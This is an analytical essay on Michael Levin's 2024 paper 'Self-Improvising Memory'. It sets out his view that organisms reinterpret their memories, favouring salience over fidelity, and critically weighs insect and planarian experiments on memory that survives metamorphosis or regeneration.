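# Michael Levin's "self-improvising memory" and the idea that memories are agents

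## The question Levin's paper asks and the ideas it starts from

Michael Levin's *Self-Improvising Memory* is about how living things use their memories and what kind of thing a memory is. It was published in the journal *Entropy* on 31 May 2024 (volume 26, issue 6, article 481) as a perspective, a paper in which a scientist argues for a way of looking at existing findings and reports no new experiments. Levin is a developmental biologist who directs the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University in Massachusetts. According to the introduction to an interview on tim.blog (2026), his laboratory works on birth defects, organ regeneration and cancer suppression, and also builds synthetic life-forms.

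That is an unusual background for a theorist of memory. Levin told the writer Michael Pollan how his work relates to memory in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with Michael Pollan of new ideas on memories and Selves*, recorded three weeks before the article came out. He thinks that cells and tissues also hold memories, for example of the shape they are supposed to build. To get cells to build something different after an injury, doctors need to know how the cells interpret these memories.

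Levin proposes that living things reinterpret their memories to suit a changed body or situation, whereas the usual view is that they read back a stored record of the past. In his terms, memory preserves *salience* (what matters for action now) over *fidelity* (the original details), and he applies this to everything from single cells to societies. Much more tentatively, with the words "I also speculate", he suggests that memories may themselves be agents in some small degree. He uses "agent" to mean a system that pursues goals with some competence, however slight. The speculation does not follow from the proposal, because a creature could reinterpret its memories without the memories themselves doing anything.

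In his conclusions, Levin writes that he has tried to give the strongest versions of his claims to see how far such ideas could go, and that the most useful view may turn out to lie between the conventional one and his own. He does not say there which parts of his view he would give up first.

### The paradox of change

The article opens with an old puzzle. A species that never changes will eventually die out because its surroundings change, but if it does change, it also disappears in a sense, since what lives on is something else. Likewise, a person must change to learn or grow, yet changing seems to end the self that was there before. Levin regards the puzzle as a matter of pure logic, so he thinks it applies to anything that persists, from the structures inside a cell to a whole evolutionary lineage. On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, he said he was still trying to find out who had stated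 it first.

Whether it is a real paradox depends on what "the same" means. A woman of sixty differs from the girl she was at six in nearly every quality, yet we count them as one person. This is puzzling only if you think of a self as a fixed structure, so that losing the structure means losing the self. Levin said much the same to Pollan, and he gives up this assumption.

His answer is that a self is a process. He credits the idea to process philosophy, the Western school that takes change to be more basic than things, and to the Buddhist teaching that there is no permanent self. On this view, a person at one instant is a kind of flat projection of something that both exists and changes, much as a shadow is of a solid body. Levin readily told Pollan that many people have said this before. He hopes to add an account of what the process does, which is to keep making sense of its own memories.

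Two years earlier, *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, had defined a self as an "illusory modelling construct" that agents create to explain their own behaviour and that of others. In 2024 Levin still calls the self a construct but denies that it is a misleading illusion. He now says that selves are both models in an observer's mind and real things that suffer, strive and have effects. He needs the stronger wording because a memory, like a self, is a pattern that exists only through constant interpretation. If such patterns were mere illusions, there would be little point in asking whether a memory could be an agent.

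### Selflets and messages from the past

Levin divides the self into slices of time to show how it can be a process. He calls each slice a *Selflet* and guesses that it lasts a few hundred milliseconds. (He told Pollan perhaps 300, but said he did not know exactly.) The image comes from a way of picturing time in relativity, with all of history as a loaf of bread and each moment as a slice.

A Selflet can access earlier Selflets only through the physical traces they left in the body, called *engrams*. On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin defined an engram broadly as anything in the brain or body that stores information and that some later observer will interpret as a memory. The observer might be the whole animal, a single cell, or a scientist. Levin doesn't specify the material, which could be RNA, protein, or the pattern of connections between nerve cells.

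Levin treats remembering as a form of reading. He describes engrams as messages between agents separated in time, and compares them with the marks some animals leave in their surroundings to guide others, such as ants' scent trails. He also gives the everyday example of a patient with anterograde amnesia, who can't form lasting new memories and relies on a notepad. Each morning, the patient has to work out what the previous day's notes mean. Levin thinks everyone does this all the time, using notes stored inside the body.

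Levin draws a close parallel between memory and ordinary conversation. Conversation carries a message from one being to another at about the same time, and memory carries one from a being to its own later self. In both cases the receiver has to interpret the message, may take it differently from how the sender meant it, and has no way to check. The philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, and Levin thinks our own past selves present a milder version of the same difficulty, since we cannot be them again and can only reconstruct them from the clues they left. The parallel connects the process view of the self to the claim about salience, because a receiver with a new body and new problems has reason to take from an old message whatever is still useful.

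Levin applies the same idea to species. He suggests that we think of an entire lineage as one very long-lived individual whose engram would be its DNA, which each new embryo interprets in its own circumstances. He admitted to Pollan that most biologists would not call DNA an engram. Extending the idea this way gives both halves of the opening paradox a single answer, but it stretches "memory" far beyond anything a psychologist would test.

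The article's most relevant evidence for slices comes from research on perception. When a yellow light and then a blue one flash in quick succession, people see a single light move across and report that it turned green on the way. The brain cannot have supplied the green before the blue light came on, yet people experience the green first. So the brain must put together what feels like one moment slightly afterwards. This fits well with a Selflet that spans a short stretch of time, but it fits equally well with a continuous process that runs a fraction of a second late, and Levin offers nothing to decide between them.

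The first figure in Levin's article draws a being as a row of slices passing messages along. In the caption, he says he is not claiming that this is *the* correct way to think about selves. He adopts this third-person view because it brings out regularities in how biology uses information. The view leaves out people's inner experience of a persistent flow, so a reader's feeling of having lasted longer than a third of a second does not refute it.

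### Agency by degrees, before 2024

The suggestion that a memory could be slightly an agent makes sense only if agency comes in degrees. Levin had argued for some years that it does. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, proposed to define an individual by the goals it can pursue, using "goal" in the engineering sense. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a set point, switches the heating on or off to narrow the gap, and measures again. Living cells do the same with their internal chemistry. Levin calls this loop the "atom" of cognition, from which he says evolution built all larger forms.

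To compare systems, Levin introduced the *cognitive light cone*: the most distant events, in space and time, that a system can measure and tries to regulate. (In physics, a light cone shows which events can affect a given event or be affected by it.) He draws it on a chart with time running upwards and all three dimensions of space combined on the horizontal axis. A tick occupies a tiny area of this chart because it senses and acts only on what is right next to it and has hardly any memory. A dog remembers a good deal, but nobody can get it to care about what will happen several miles away in two weeks. Human memory goes back most of a century, and some people worry about the eventual fate of the sun.

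That last case shows a small problem with the definition, because nobody can do much about the sun. Later papers clarified it. Doctor and colleagues distinguish what an agent can physically reach from what it can care about, and they allow an agent to care about things beyond its reach. The cone measures the size of a system's goals, so sharper eyesight alone doesn't enlarge it.

Light cones can also shrink, and Levin had experiments to cite in support. Cells in a healthy body exchange electrical signals with their neighbours and together maintain organs for decades. A cancer cell has dropped out of this network. Levin thinks its self has shrunk from the whole body to a single cell, which treats everything else as its surroundings and may kill its host, and so itself, within a year. If that is right, changing the electrical state of cells should be enough to start or stop a cancer. In tadpoles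 with normal genes, researchers made pigment cells behave like a spreading melanoma by altering the voltage of certain other cells. They also kept human cancer genes from producing their usual tumours by shifting voltage the opposite way. A biologist could accept all these results about electrical signalling without saying that a cell's self had shrunk. Levin's reply is that a metaphor is worth using if it leads people to experiments they would not otherwise have tried.

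Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, added a second way of ranking systems, by what it takes to change their behaviour. He calls this the axis of persuadability. A mechanical clock is at the bottom end. Rewards and arguments have no effect on it, so changing its behaviour means understanding the mechanism and rebuilding it. Simple self-regulating devices are somewhat further along, because their behaviour can be changed by resetting the target. Trainable animals are around the middle. People have taught pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Wiring that ability up neuron by neuron would be hopeless, but the trainers did not need to know anything about pigeon brains. Human beings are at the far end, because a good argument can change what they want.

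Experiments have to settle where a system belongs on this axis. The right place is wherever the tools give the most prediction and control for the least effort. Ordinary thermodynamics explains how a thermos flask keeps its contents hot or cold, so nobody needs to say that the flask knows which to do. A system's place therefore depends partly on who is dealing with it and for what purpose. Levin told Pollan that an orthopaedic surgeon does well to treat a patient as a machine, but that a psychotherapist who did so would be terrible.

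Levin argues from gradual change that no sharp line separates minds from mechanisms. No animal without real preferences ever gave birth to one that had them, and engineers can now combine living tissue with machinery in any proportion. This is a good argument against a sudden boundary, but a weaker one for finding a little agency everywhere, since some men are completely bald even though no exact number of hairs marks where baldness begins. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026), his newest statement, does set a minimum by requiring at least persistence and plasticity. This means that the system keeps working towards its goal despite difficulties and can reach it from different starting points, which a thermostat does and a lump of granite does not. This requirement is slightly at odds with the 2022 paper, where Levin wrote that a minimal kind of goal-directedness is present throughout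 physics.

Other researchers dispute where he places particular systems. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) complain that it is often unclear whether Levin means that cells and tissues have goals or only that they act as if they had them. They propose testing whether a system can keep itself going when moved elsewhere within its normal surroundings. Most whole organisms and many cells pass. Most tissues and organs fail because a surgeon has to reconnect them in just the right way, so Bourrat and Barron conclude that these are poor candidates for having goals of their own.

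That quarrel is about physical systems, and so was Levin's whole continuum before 2024. He had ranked cells, tissues, animals, machines and swarms, and treated memories as something these systems have. In the 2022 paper, one mark of a self is that it owns memories that none of its parts own. Levin also wrote there that each memory is a communication between past and future selves, but the selves were the agents and the memory was only what passed between them.

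## Memory as reinterpretation rather than storage

If a memory is a message from an earlier self, the present self still has to interpret it. Levin's firmer claim is that living things reinterpret what they remember. He provisionally calls this ability *mnemonic improvisation* and describes it as rewriting information and remapping it onto new media and into new contexts. Remapping a lesson means using it where its original details no longer apply.

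The argument for this runs through the whole article. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Bodies and their surroundings change in ways that no organism can predict.
2. After such a change, a detail stored earlier may be useless.
3. Learning compresses experience. An animal keeps a general rule and drops most of the particulars.
4. A compressed code does not come with instructions for its own use.
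5. So recall has to interpret, and evolution favours creatures that preserve salience over creatures that preserve fidelity.

On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin contrasted animals with computers. Engineers make the bottom layer of a computer as dependable as they can, so programmers don't have to worry about transistors burning out. Animals have no such dependable layer, because their proteins break down, their cells die, and every lineage picks up mutations.

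### The caterpillar and the leaf

For years Levin wondered where a memory is stored during metamorphosis, while a caterpillar's brain breaks down and a butterfly's forms. Then, on a walk with his father, it struck him that how the butterfly uses the memory was even more puzzling.

Suppose a caterpillar learns that a red disc means leaves. It crawls to them using muscle movements suited to a soft body with no hard parts to push against. The butterfly it becomes has hard parts, wings and different eyes, and it wants nectar, not leaves. If it replayed the caterpillar's memory exactly, it would get directions for crawling to something it doesn't want. For the lesson to be useful, "leaves" has to become "food" and "crawl there" has to become "fly there".

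As a thought experiment, leaving aside what real insects do, the caterpillar example supports the second premise well, but it is a weaker example of improvisation. Every caterpillar of a species turns into the same kind of butterfly, so natural selection has had many generations to build a fixed conversion from one body to the other. The memory may not even need much conversion. Levin allowed on the podcast that the lesson might be about pleasure in general. If the caterpillar had simply learned "red is good", that lesson would already be general enough for a butterfly to use.

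### The bowtie

Levin uses what engineers call a *bowtie* to explain how a lesson becomes general. Many inputs enter on the wide left side, which in learning are the details of many experiences. The narrow middle compresses them into a small code, which Levin takes to be the engram. On the right side, a reader expands the code into whatever the present situation requires. One of his examples is a written score, which musicians can play on a different instrument.

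Levin thinks all learning has to compress its material like this. A creature that memorised every detail would do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones, a fault machine-learning researchers call overtraining.

The standard machine with this shape is the *autoencoder*, a neural network with two halves. The encoder turns an input, such as a picture, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into a picture. During training, a program compares the result with the original and adjusts both halves to reduce the difference. The list is too short to record every pixel, so the network can succeed only by capturing regularities that the pictures share.

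Suppose someone observes 100 pairs of numbers, such as (1, 2), (3, 6) and (10, 20), and every pair lies on the line y = 2x. They can compress these 200 numbers into one, the slope, which is 2. If they keep only the 2, they can no longer tell whether (7, 14) was among the pairs, or how many pairs there were. But they can calculate y for values of x they never observed, such as y = 2,000 when x = 1,000. The 2 doesn't help a reader who doesn't know that it is a slope, because it could also be a house number or stand for the line y = x + 2.

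Levin emphasizes that a well-compressed message looks random, because compression removes whatever a reader could predict from the rest. The message also has no "meta-data" to explain it. He concludes that the later reader cannot simply deduce what an engram means and has to interpret it creatively.

That does not follow. A zip file looks random too, and any computer will unpack it the same way every time. The autoencoder is an even clearer case. If you train one on the 100 pairs and allow it a code of only one number, the simplest solution is to use each pair's x as the code and keep the slope in the decoder, as a fixed setting that doubles its input. After training, the decoder just does arithmetic. So the instructions missing from a code can be built into its reader, and the fourth premise leaves open whether the reading is creative or mechanical.

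Things are different if the reader changes, for example by starting to measure x in units half as long. Every value of x doubles, so the rule that fits is now y = x. A reader who knows about the new units can halve the slope, but one who doesn't must find the right slope by trial and error. Levin's argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise, because improvisation is necessary only when the body or the world has changed in a way the inherited decoder doesn't account for.

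### Invented reasons and altered memories

Levin's human evidence starts with people who explain their own behaviour wrongly. In one case, a clinician made a patient laugh without warning by using an electrode in the patient's brain. Such patients often say they were thinking of a funny joke. Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, do something similar. When the left hand acts for reasons the speaking half has no access to, the patient makes up a reason and believes it. This is *confabulation* in the ordinary sense. Levin wants to remove the word's negative connotation and use it for any reinterpretation that helps a creature cope.

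He also cites findings that recalling a memory changes it, an effect therapists use in treating trauma. But it is unclear what exactly changes. Rugg and Renoult (2025), in *The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations*, review experiments in which people learned one list of items and later a second. Those reminded of the first list just before learning the second included more items from the second when they recalled the first. The reminder may have made the old memory open to change, so that new items entered it, or it may have tied both lists to the same setting, so that thinking of one brings up the other. In a recent experiment with rodents, a reminder led to a new group of memory cells that overlapped little or not at all with the original group.

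Rugg and Renoult conclude that it is uncertain whether recall ever rewrites a stored trace. The old trace may survive, with a newer one recalled instead. Levin could accept this, since he cares mostly about which lesson the animal ends up using. But it would mean brains do a good deal of plain storage and might still hold a faithful version of the memory.

### Tails, legs and kidney tubules

Levin thinks that bodies reinterpret too. His simplest case is monensin, a chemical that lets sodium into cells and so changes their voltage. He reports that it triggers tail growth in tadpoles and leg growth in froglets, never the reverse. The tadpole result is well documented. According to the review *Voltage-gated sodium channels and cancer*, tadpoles make more of a particular sodium channel about 18 hours after losing their tails. When researchers blocked the channel, the tails did not regrow. Monensin,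 which lets sodium in by another route, restored regrowth.

Levin reads the signal as "build whatever normally goes at this location". This is a fair summary of the result, and it matters for medicine because a doctor would not have to specify every bone and nerve of a new leg. But the result is weak evidence of interpretation, because what to build may already be determined in the stump before any monensin arrives. Similarly, a start button sets off washing on a washing machine and drying on a dryer, but the two machines don't understand the signal differently.

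His other case is better, because animals are less likely to have evolved a response to it. In 1945 the biologist Gerhard Fankhauser published studies of salamander larvae with one to five sets of chromosomes (two is normal). Extra sets make the cells larger, but the animals stay about the same size, so they have fewer cells. Held (2025), in *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster*, describes how the ducts of the larval kidney keep the same diameter and wall thickness, with the cells changing shape to make up for their smaller number. In larvae with five sets of chromosomes, a single cell bends into a half circle.

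Sources differ on how far the number of cells falls. *What determines cell size?*, a review that discusses the same work, gives five or six cells around a normal tubule and two in an animal with five sets of chromosomes. Levin wrote in 2022 of eight to ten cells in a normal tubule, falling to one, wrapped around itself, when the cells are really huge. The difference matters to him because he sees a switch of method, from many cells coordinating with one another to one cell bending its internal skeleton. Two cells that each form a half circle are weaker evidence for such a switch, because they still have to meet and join. The constant diameter is impressive whichever figures are right.

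Cells may not have to interpret anything to do this. Held mentions a rival explanation by the biologists John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner, who think this flexibility is hard-wired into the way organs form. He adds that we do not yet understand how embryonic cells "know" that they should change shape. He does offer a mechanical explanation for the constant size of the body as a whole. Signalling chemicals spread out from a source and thin with distance, and this can set the length of a leg whatever the size of its cells, so a fixed mechanism can work even in a new situation.

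### Why DNA counts as an engram

These cases explain why Levin calls DNA the engram of a lineage. A body of many cells passes through a single cell, the egg, which is the narrow middle in the bowtie picture. The embryo has to expand that cell into a whole animal again, and it cannot rely on having the usual number or size of cells, or even the usual amount of DNA. It does not follow its DNA exactly, Levin told Pollan, so a salamander with enormous cells still develops working kidneys.

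Levin also proposes a reason why evolution would favour such flexibility. If an embryo can correct its own defects, a healthy adult may have good genes or may have repaired the effects of poor ones. Natural selection acts on the adult, so it does not favour one over the other. It therefore does less to improve the genes and more to improve the ability to repair, which hides the quality of the genes further and reinforces the cycle. Levin said on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that his group had seen this happen in computer models.

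But DNA fits his scheme only in part. Cells copy it with great accuracy and correct most of the errors, so what a lineage stores, it stores faithfully. The flexibility is all in the reading. This suggests that salience and fidelity are not really rivals, and that a faithful store may be just what a flexible reader needs. Nor does the egg sum up the parent's life in the way that the slope sums up the 100 pairs. The parent's cells contained this DNA all along, and hardly anything that the parent learned has changed it. (Levin points to growing evidence that some general states, such as stress, do get through.)

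Some animals do well without much flexibility. The very successful roundworm *C. elegans* builds its body through an almost fixed sequence of cell divisions. Levin puts it at the hardwired end of a range, with amphibians somewhere in the middle, and lists what determines a species' place on this range as a subject for future research. The fifth premise therefore holds for some lineages at most.

### How far a memory can stray from the past

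Levin uses "confabulation" for things that have little in common. The patient who invents a joke says something false, while a butterfly that treats red as a sign of food may well be right. A kidney tubule is neither true nor false; it can only work or fail to work. All three fit something to present circumstances, but the success of the butterfly and the tubule is not evidence that making things up about the past is useful.

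Putting coherence ahead of accuracy would often be dangerous. If you have eaten a berry that made you ill, you need to remember which berry it was, and a coherent story about the wrong one is worse than none. Rugg and Renoult note that memories of complex events sometimes stay highly accurate for a long time, even when people didn't try to memorise them.

Many psychologists and philosophers agree with Levin that remembering involves construction. When you recall a New Year's party from a few years ago, you probably fill in who was there partly from knowing who usually comes. Rugg and Renoult accept this, but they count something as a memory only if you would not have it had the event never happened. Each time you recall the party, you may store it again, so a chain of copies links the original evening to what you remember now. If the copies change too much, the chain breaks, and you are imagining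 the party rather than remembering it.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard argued in 2014 that storing only the gist of events takes fewer resources than storing everything and works better in a changing world. *When remembering gets it wrong* (Bensusan, 2025) explains that De Brigard sees memory as part of a larger system for thinking about what might happen or might have happened, so many errors of memory are by-products of something useful. This is close to Levin's view. But De Brigard later insisted that there must be traces, because if two people see the same event and only one remembers it, something must have stayed behind in that person. He agreed with the philosopher Sarah Robins, who has written on whether engrams can be stable, that nerve tissue changes too much to keep a fixed content, and he kept the trace only as a causal link. Rugg and Renoult are more hopeful about stability.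 By one estimate, mice replace all the tiny spines that carry connections between cells in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, within three to six weeks, but a group of cells may keep an engram stable as its members change.

Bensusan's own account does not include traces of this kind. He holds that what is retained gets definite content only when it is retrieved, and that memory is everywhere, in genetic codes and ruins as well as in brains. He objects that De Brigard treats human memory as a second-best substitute for a perfect record, when no memory could be a perfect record.

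Like Bensusan, Levin regards reinterpretation as the proper function of memory and finds it far outside the brain. He also keeps the causal link to the past, because his account, like De Brigard's, needs a physical trace. But he sets no condition like Rugg and Renoult's, and does not say how much of the message can be lost before a creative reading becomes fiction.

Levin could reply that salience limits how far a memory can be reinterpreted. In the caterpillar case, he writes that the basic relationship learned remains salient in the new body. The butterfly may drink nectar instead of eating leaves and fly instead of crawling, but red still has to mean food. Likewise, a reader can apply the slope of 2 to any x but cannot change it to 3. I think this is the right reply, and it gives Levin a way to tell a good reinterpretation from a bad one.

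It also makes his claim more modest, because a memory then preserves the relationship and only the details are open to reinterpretation. The creature also has to decide what matters while it is learning, before it knows what will change. No interpreter, however creative, can recover a detail that the code left out. If it later matters whether (7, 14) was among the pairs, you can't work that out from the slope. Rugg and Renoult discuss a proposal that the brain forms a general memory of an event at the same time as a detailed one, which may partly protect people from this loss.

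## What the insect and flatworm experiments show

Levin's caterpillar is a thought experiment, but biologists have trained real insects before metamorphosis and tested them afterwards. Others have trained flatworms, cut off their heads and tested them once new heads had grown. For each experiment, we can ask whether the animal learned anything, whether the memory survived, and whether the animal reinterpreted it. Levin's claim is about the third question, which arises only if the answer to the first two is yes.

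### Hornworms that kept an aversion

In *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis*, Blackiston, Silva Casey and Weiss (2008) studied the tobacco hornworm, a large caterpillar that turns into a hawk moth. In each of eight trials, they exposed caterpillars to the odour of ethyl acetate, a solvent, and then gave them a mild electric shock. They later put each caterpillar in a Y-shaped apparatus for ten minutes, with the odour in one arm and ordinary air in the other. Of 41 trained caterpillars, 78% chose the ordinary air. Caterpillars exposed to only the odour or only the shock had no preference, and neither did those shocked before they smelled the odour. The trained group had therefore learned that the odour came before a shock.

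About a month later, 27 of the trained animals were given the same test again, now as moths, and 77% avoided the odour. Washing the pupae of trained caterpillars made no difference, and putting the odour on the pupae of untrained ones did not produce an aversion. The aversion therefore came from what the hornworms had learned as caterpillars, not from solvent that clung to the pupa and affected the moth as it emerged.

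The timing of the training seemed to matter. Hornworm caterpillars grow through five stages. Of those trained at the third stage, 81% still avoided the odour at the fifth, but the group no longer avoided it as moths. Blackiston and colleagues suggest that the early memory depended on nerve cells that lose their connections during metamorphosis, and the later memory on cells that keep theirs. However, they had only 15 moths from the early group, and at least 12 would have had to avoid the odour for the result to be statistically significant. Even if these moths had remembered as well as those trained later, the result would have reached significance only slightly more than half the time, so the early memory may not have been lost.

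The moths may not have had to reinterpret what they learned as larvae. Larvae and moths faced the same odour in the same apparatus, and the right response was to avoid it. The moths didn't have to turn a lesson about leaves into one about nectar. They smelled the odour with new antennae and walked away on new legs, but a lesson as general as "this smell is bad" would have needed no conversion.

### Fruit flies and the missing connections

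Biologists know the memory circuits of fruit flies in much more detail. Both larvae and adults link odours with rewards and punishments in the mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures. Kenyon cells carry information about the odour. Input neurons signal a reward or a punishment, and output neurons push the animal to approach or avoid the odour.

Truman, Price and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphosis of memory circuits in Drosophila*, followed 28 of the 32 kinds of larval input and output neuron through metamorphosis. Some died, and some stayed in the mushroom bodies in a changed form. Others joined different circuits, including two that ended up in the part of the adult brain that handles vision. No larval pairing of an input neuron with an output neuron lasted into the adult.

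This rules out the simplest way for a fly to carry a memory into adulthood, by keeping the relevant connections. It also makes Blackiston and colleagues' explanation less likely. They had reasoned from fruit flies that a later-forming type of Kenyon cell might preserve the hornworms' memory, but according to Truman and colleagues, a fly larva's mushroom bodies use only the earliest type. Hornworms may be different, or they may store the memory somewhere else. A commentary called *The making of a maggot brain* concludes that larval memories in *Drosophila* seem to be wiped out or at least "massively reconfigured". Levin would welcome reconfiguration, but someone would have to test the flies to find out which is right, because a map of connections can't show it.

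Tully, Cambiazo and Kruse (1994), in *Memory through metamorphosis in normal and mutant Drosophila*, found evidence that fruit flies can retain a memory through metamorphosis. They shocked larvae in the presence of an odour, and the adults still avoided that odour eight days later. Odour alone or shock alone did not have this effect.

Three decades later, Poppinga, Mika and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila*, got the opposite result. They gave larvae five spaced rounds of training and confirmed that the larvae remembered five hours later. Flies given the same training as larvae showed no memory as adults. The adults still showed no memory when the team genetically blocked pruning, the process by which larval Kenyon cells lose their branches. In another experiment, the team replaced the shock with strong salt and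 tested half of each trained group as larvae and half as adults. Again, only the larvae remembered.

Poppinga and colleagues caution that a memory might have lasted briefly and then faded, because their flies were three to seven days old when tested and Tully's were two or three. They also note that Tully's team gave eight rounds of training, while theirs gave five. Blocking pruning in one type of cell may not have saved its connections, because the cells it connects to could still have changed. The experiments also covered only one species, and other researchers have reported retention in house flies, beetles, another moth and a parasitic wasp.

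The new experiments are stronger than the old one because they include two kinds of punishment and a check that the larvae had formed a lasting memory. They make it doubtful that fruit flies keep such memories for long, but they do not refute the hornworm result. Repeating Tully's procedure exactly, with adults of the same age, would be a fairer test of the 1994 claim.

Poppinga and colleagues also could not tell whether the flies had lost the memory or failed to retrieve it. Training the adults again would be one way to find out. If they learned faster than adults with no earlier training, something must have remained. Psychologists call this advantage *savings*, and the best-known recent flatworm experiment depends on it.

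### Flatworms with new heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body, including the head and brain, from a small piece. In the 1950s the psychologist James McConnell reported that worms regrown from the tails of trained worms remembered their training. Some laboratories replicated the result but others could not, and by the end of the 1970s most psychologists had stopped working with planarians.

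Shomrat and Levin (2013), in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, tried to test the question more reliably. They kept one group of worms for ten days in dishes with a rough floor and fed them liver there. A control group got the same food in smooth dishes. Later, they put each worm alone in a rough-floored dish with a dab of liver under a bright light. Planarians dislike light, so a worm had to overcome its caution to eat. A camera recorded how long each worm took to spend three minutes in a row in the lit quarter of the dish. Worms familiar with the rough floor did so sooner, even about two weeks after training, which is long enough to grow a new head.

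Shomrat and Levin then cut the heads off trained and untrained worms and let the remaining pieces regrow. In a direct test, the regrown worms from the trained group were slightly faster to feed, but the difference was not significant. Next, they gave both groups one refresher session, feeding them in the rough-floored dish. Four days later, the previously trained worms were significantly faster (P = 0.027). The single session had helped them more than it helped the others, an effect known as savings.

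The evidence is suggestive but thin. The test was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in the predicted direction. Shomrat and Levin had a reason for this, because work from 1962 had predicted the direction, but a two-tailed test would give a P value of about 0.054, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A second measure, the number of worms that settled within eight minutes, gave a stronger result (P = 0.013, also one-tailed). The outcome depended on how hungry the worms were, and the researchers had tried various periods without food to find what worked best. They also excluded worms that did not settle within an hour. None of this is improper, but an independent repeat that fixed all of these choices in advance would be very valuable.

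Shomrat and Levin's preferred explanation for the effect, if it is real, is that some trace of the memory remained in the headless body and shaped the new brain as it grew. They also consider a simpler explanation, that ten days on a rough floor may have changed the nerves in the rest of the body, for example by making them more sensitive to rough surfaces. The new brain could then start out blank but learn faster during the refresher because it received a stronger signal. They think this is less likely because finding food in bright light is a complicated task, but they cannot exclude it.

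A new brain that made sense of a trace left by an old one would be a striking example of what Levin's later theory describes, a Selflet reading a message it did not write, but a blank brain with sensitive nerves would not be reading anything. Either way, the regrown worm had the same kind of body as before and met the same floor and food, so the task did not require it to adapt the old lesson.

### Newer flatworm results

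Samuel, Hakes and colleagues (2026), in *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria*, report a stronger effect. Their worms naturally preferred a rough floor to a smooth one. Over 12 days, the team gave them sugar solution on the smooth floor, and afterwards the worms spent about two thirds of a half-hour test on that floor. The team then cut six trained worms in two and waited a week. The worms regrown from the tails preferred the smooth floor without retraining, as did those regrown from the heads.

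Six worms are very few, and both results only just reached significance. More seriously, the team did not test any untrained worms after regrowth, so regrowth itself might have changed which floor the worms preferred. One group, given sugar together with a drug that blocks the effect of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, had not learned to prefer the smooth floor and could have served as a comparison. But the article gives this group's preference after regrowth as rough in one place and smooth in another.

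Samuel and colleagues also tested pieces of worm straight after cutting. Half an hour later, 27 of 30 pieces from trained worms were on the smooth floor, compared with 4 of 20 from untrained worms. Half of the pieces were tails, which have no brain. If tails can act on the training by themselves, there is no need to assume that a new brain reads an old trace. Shomrat and Levin's headless pieces, however, ignored food even when they passed right beside it. The two observations may be compatible, since staying on one kind of floor is a much simpler task than finding food. Samuel and colleagues treat their result only as supporting evidence, because a freshly cut worm may be reacting to its injury.

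Results were less encouraging for a harder task. In the master's thesis *Probing the Limits of Memory*, Forde (2025) rewarded planarians with cocaine or methamphetamine for entering their less preferred arm of a Y-shaped maze. Two experiments gave preliminary signs of learning and two did not. Forde found no conclusive evidence that worms regrown from tails remembered the training, but the original worms' learning was so weak that there would have been little to remember.

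Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, returned to the first question, whether the worms learn. They copied a procedure from the 1960s as closely as they could, pairing a light with a shock 125 times. The worms in the original study contracted more and more often when the light came on, but those in the new study did not. The team also found no learning with a more recent procedure, with ultraviolet light, or in a second species.

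They also found that a worm's movements are hard to judge by eye. When three people marked contractions in the same videos, all three agreed on only 28% of them. This raises doubts about the early studies that relied on human observers, including McConnell's reports of memory in regrown worms. It is less of a problem for Shomrat and Levin, who used a camera and a computer to track where each worm went.

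Kelso and colleagues do not conclude that planarians cannot learn. Other researchers have had more success using light and shock with another species, and Hackenberg, in *The Worm that Wouldn't Die*, calls those experiments perhaps the clearest evidence of planarian learning. The 2013 finding remains unsettled because neither 2026 team repeated the experiment. Neither used the original species or the rough-floored dish. Samuel and colleagues used a sugar reward, while Kelso and colleagues used shocks and did not test memory after regrowth.

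### How many heads to grow

For Levin, the shape that a worm's cells are supposed to build is also a memory, which he calls pattern memory. One of his examples comes from deer farmers, who know that a wound to an antler can produce an extra branch at the same place in later years, even though the deer has shed the wounded antler.

The effect is more dramatic in planarians. Researchers briefly gave worms a drug that blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. According to the review *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, the worms then regrew with two heads. When researchers cut them again in plain water, long after the drug had left their bodies, they again grew two heads.

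The altered body plan clearly persisted outside the brain. But the worms had not learned anything about their surroundings, and they did not adapt what they retained. Each piece faithfully rebuilt the altered plan, with a head where a tail would normally be, whether or not this helped the worm. In Levin's terms, this looks more like fidelity than salience.

The two-headed worms make it easier to believe that a tail could hold a memory. Many kinds of cell have the channels that nerve cells use for signalling, and the review *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* argues that tissues all over the body can record in their electrical circuits what has happened to them. But a setting for the number of heads is much simpler to store than a learned association between rough floors and liver.

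### Injected memories

Levin also cites two cases in which researchers put the information into the animal. Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, shocked the tails of sea slugs until a light touch made them pull in their siphon, a fleshy spout, for almost a minute instead of about a second. They then injected RNA from the slugs' nervous systems into seven untrained slugs. A day later these slugs pulled in their siphons for 38 seconds on average, against 5 seconds for seven slugs that had received RNA from untrained donors. But the recipients had become more reactive in general and had not learned to associate two things. The same RNA also made sensory nerve cells in a dish more excitable, so it may act more like a stimulant than like information the recipient has to interpret. In the other case,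 Hepper and Waldman (1992) injected odours into frog eggs. An embryo surrounded by an odour can learn it directly, without receiving another animal's memory.

### What a test of remapping would need

A test of remapping needs a situation where replaying the old lesson and adapting it lead to different behaviour. Suppose caterpillars learn to expect leaves with one odour and relief from heat with another. As moths, they can no longer eat leaves, and they have never tasted nectar. If they have turned "leaves" into "food", hungry moths should look for nectar near the first odour and not near the second. If they remember only that both odours were good, they should approach both equally. Letting some moths drink their fill beforehand would provide a check, because it should make the first odour much less appealing but not the second.

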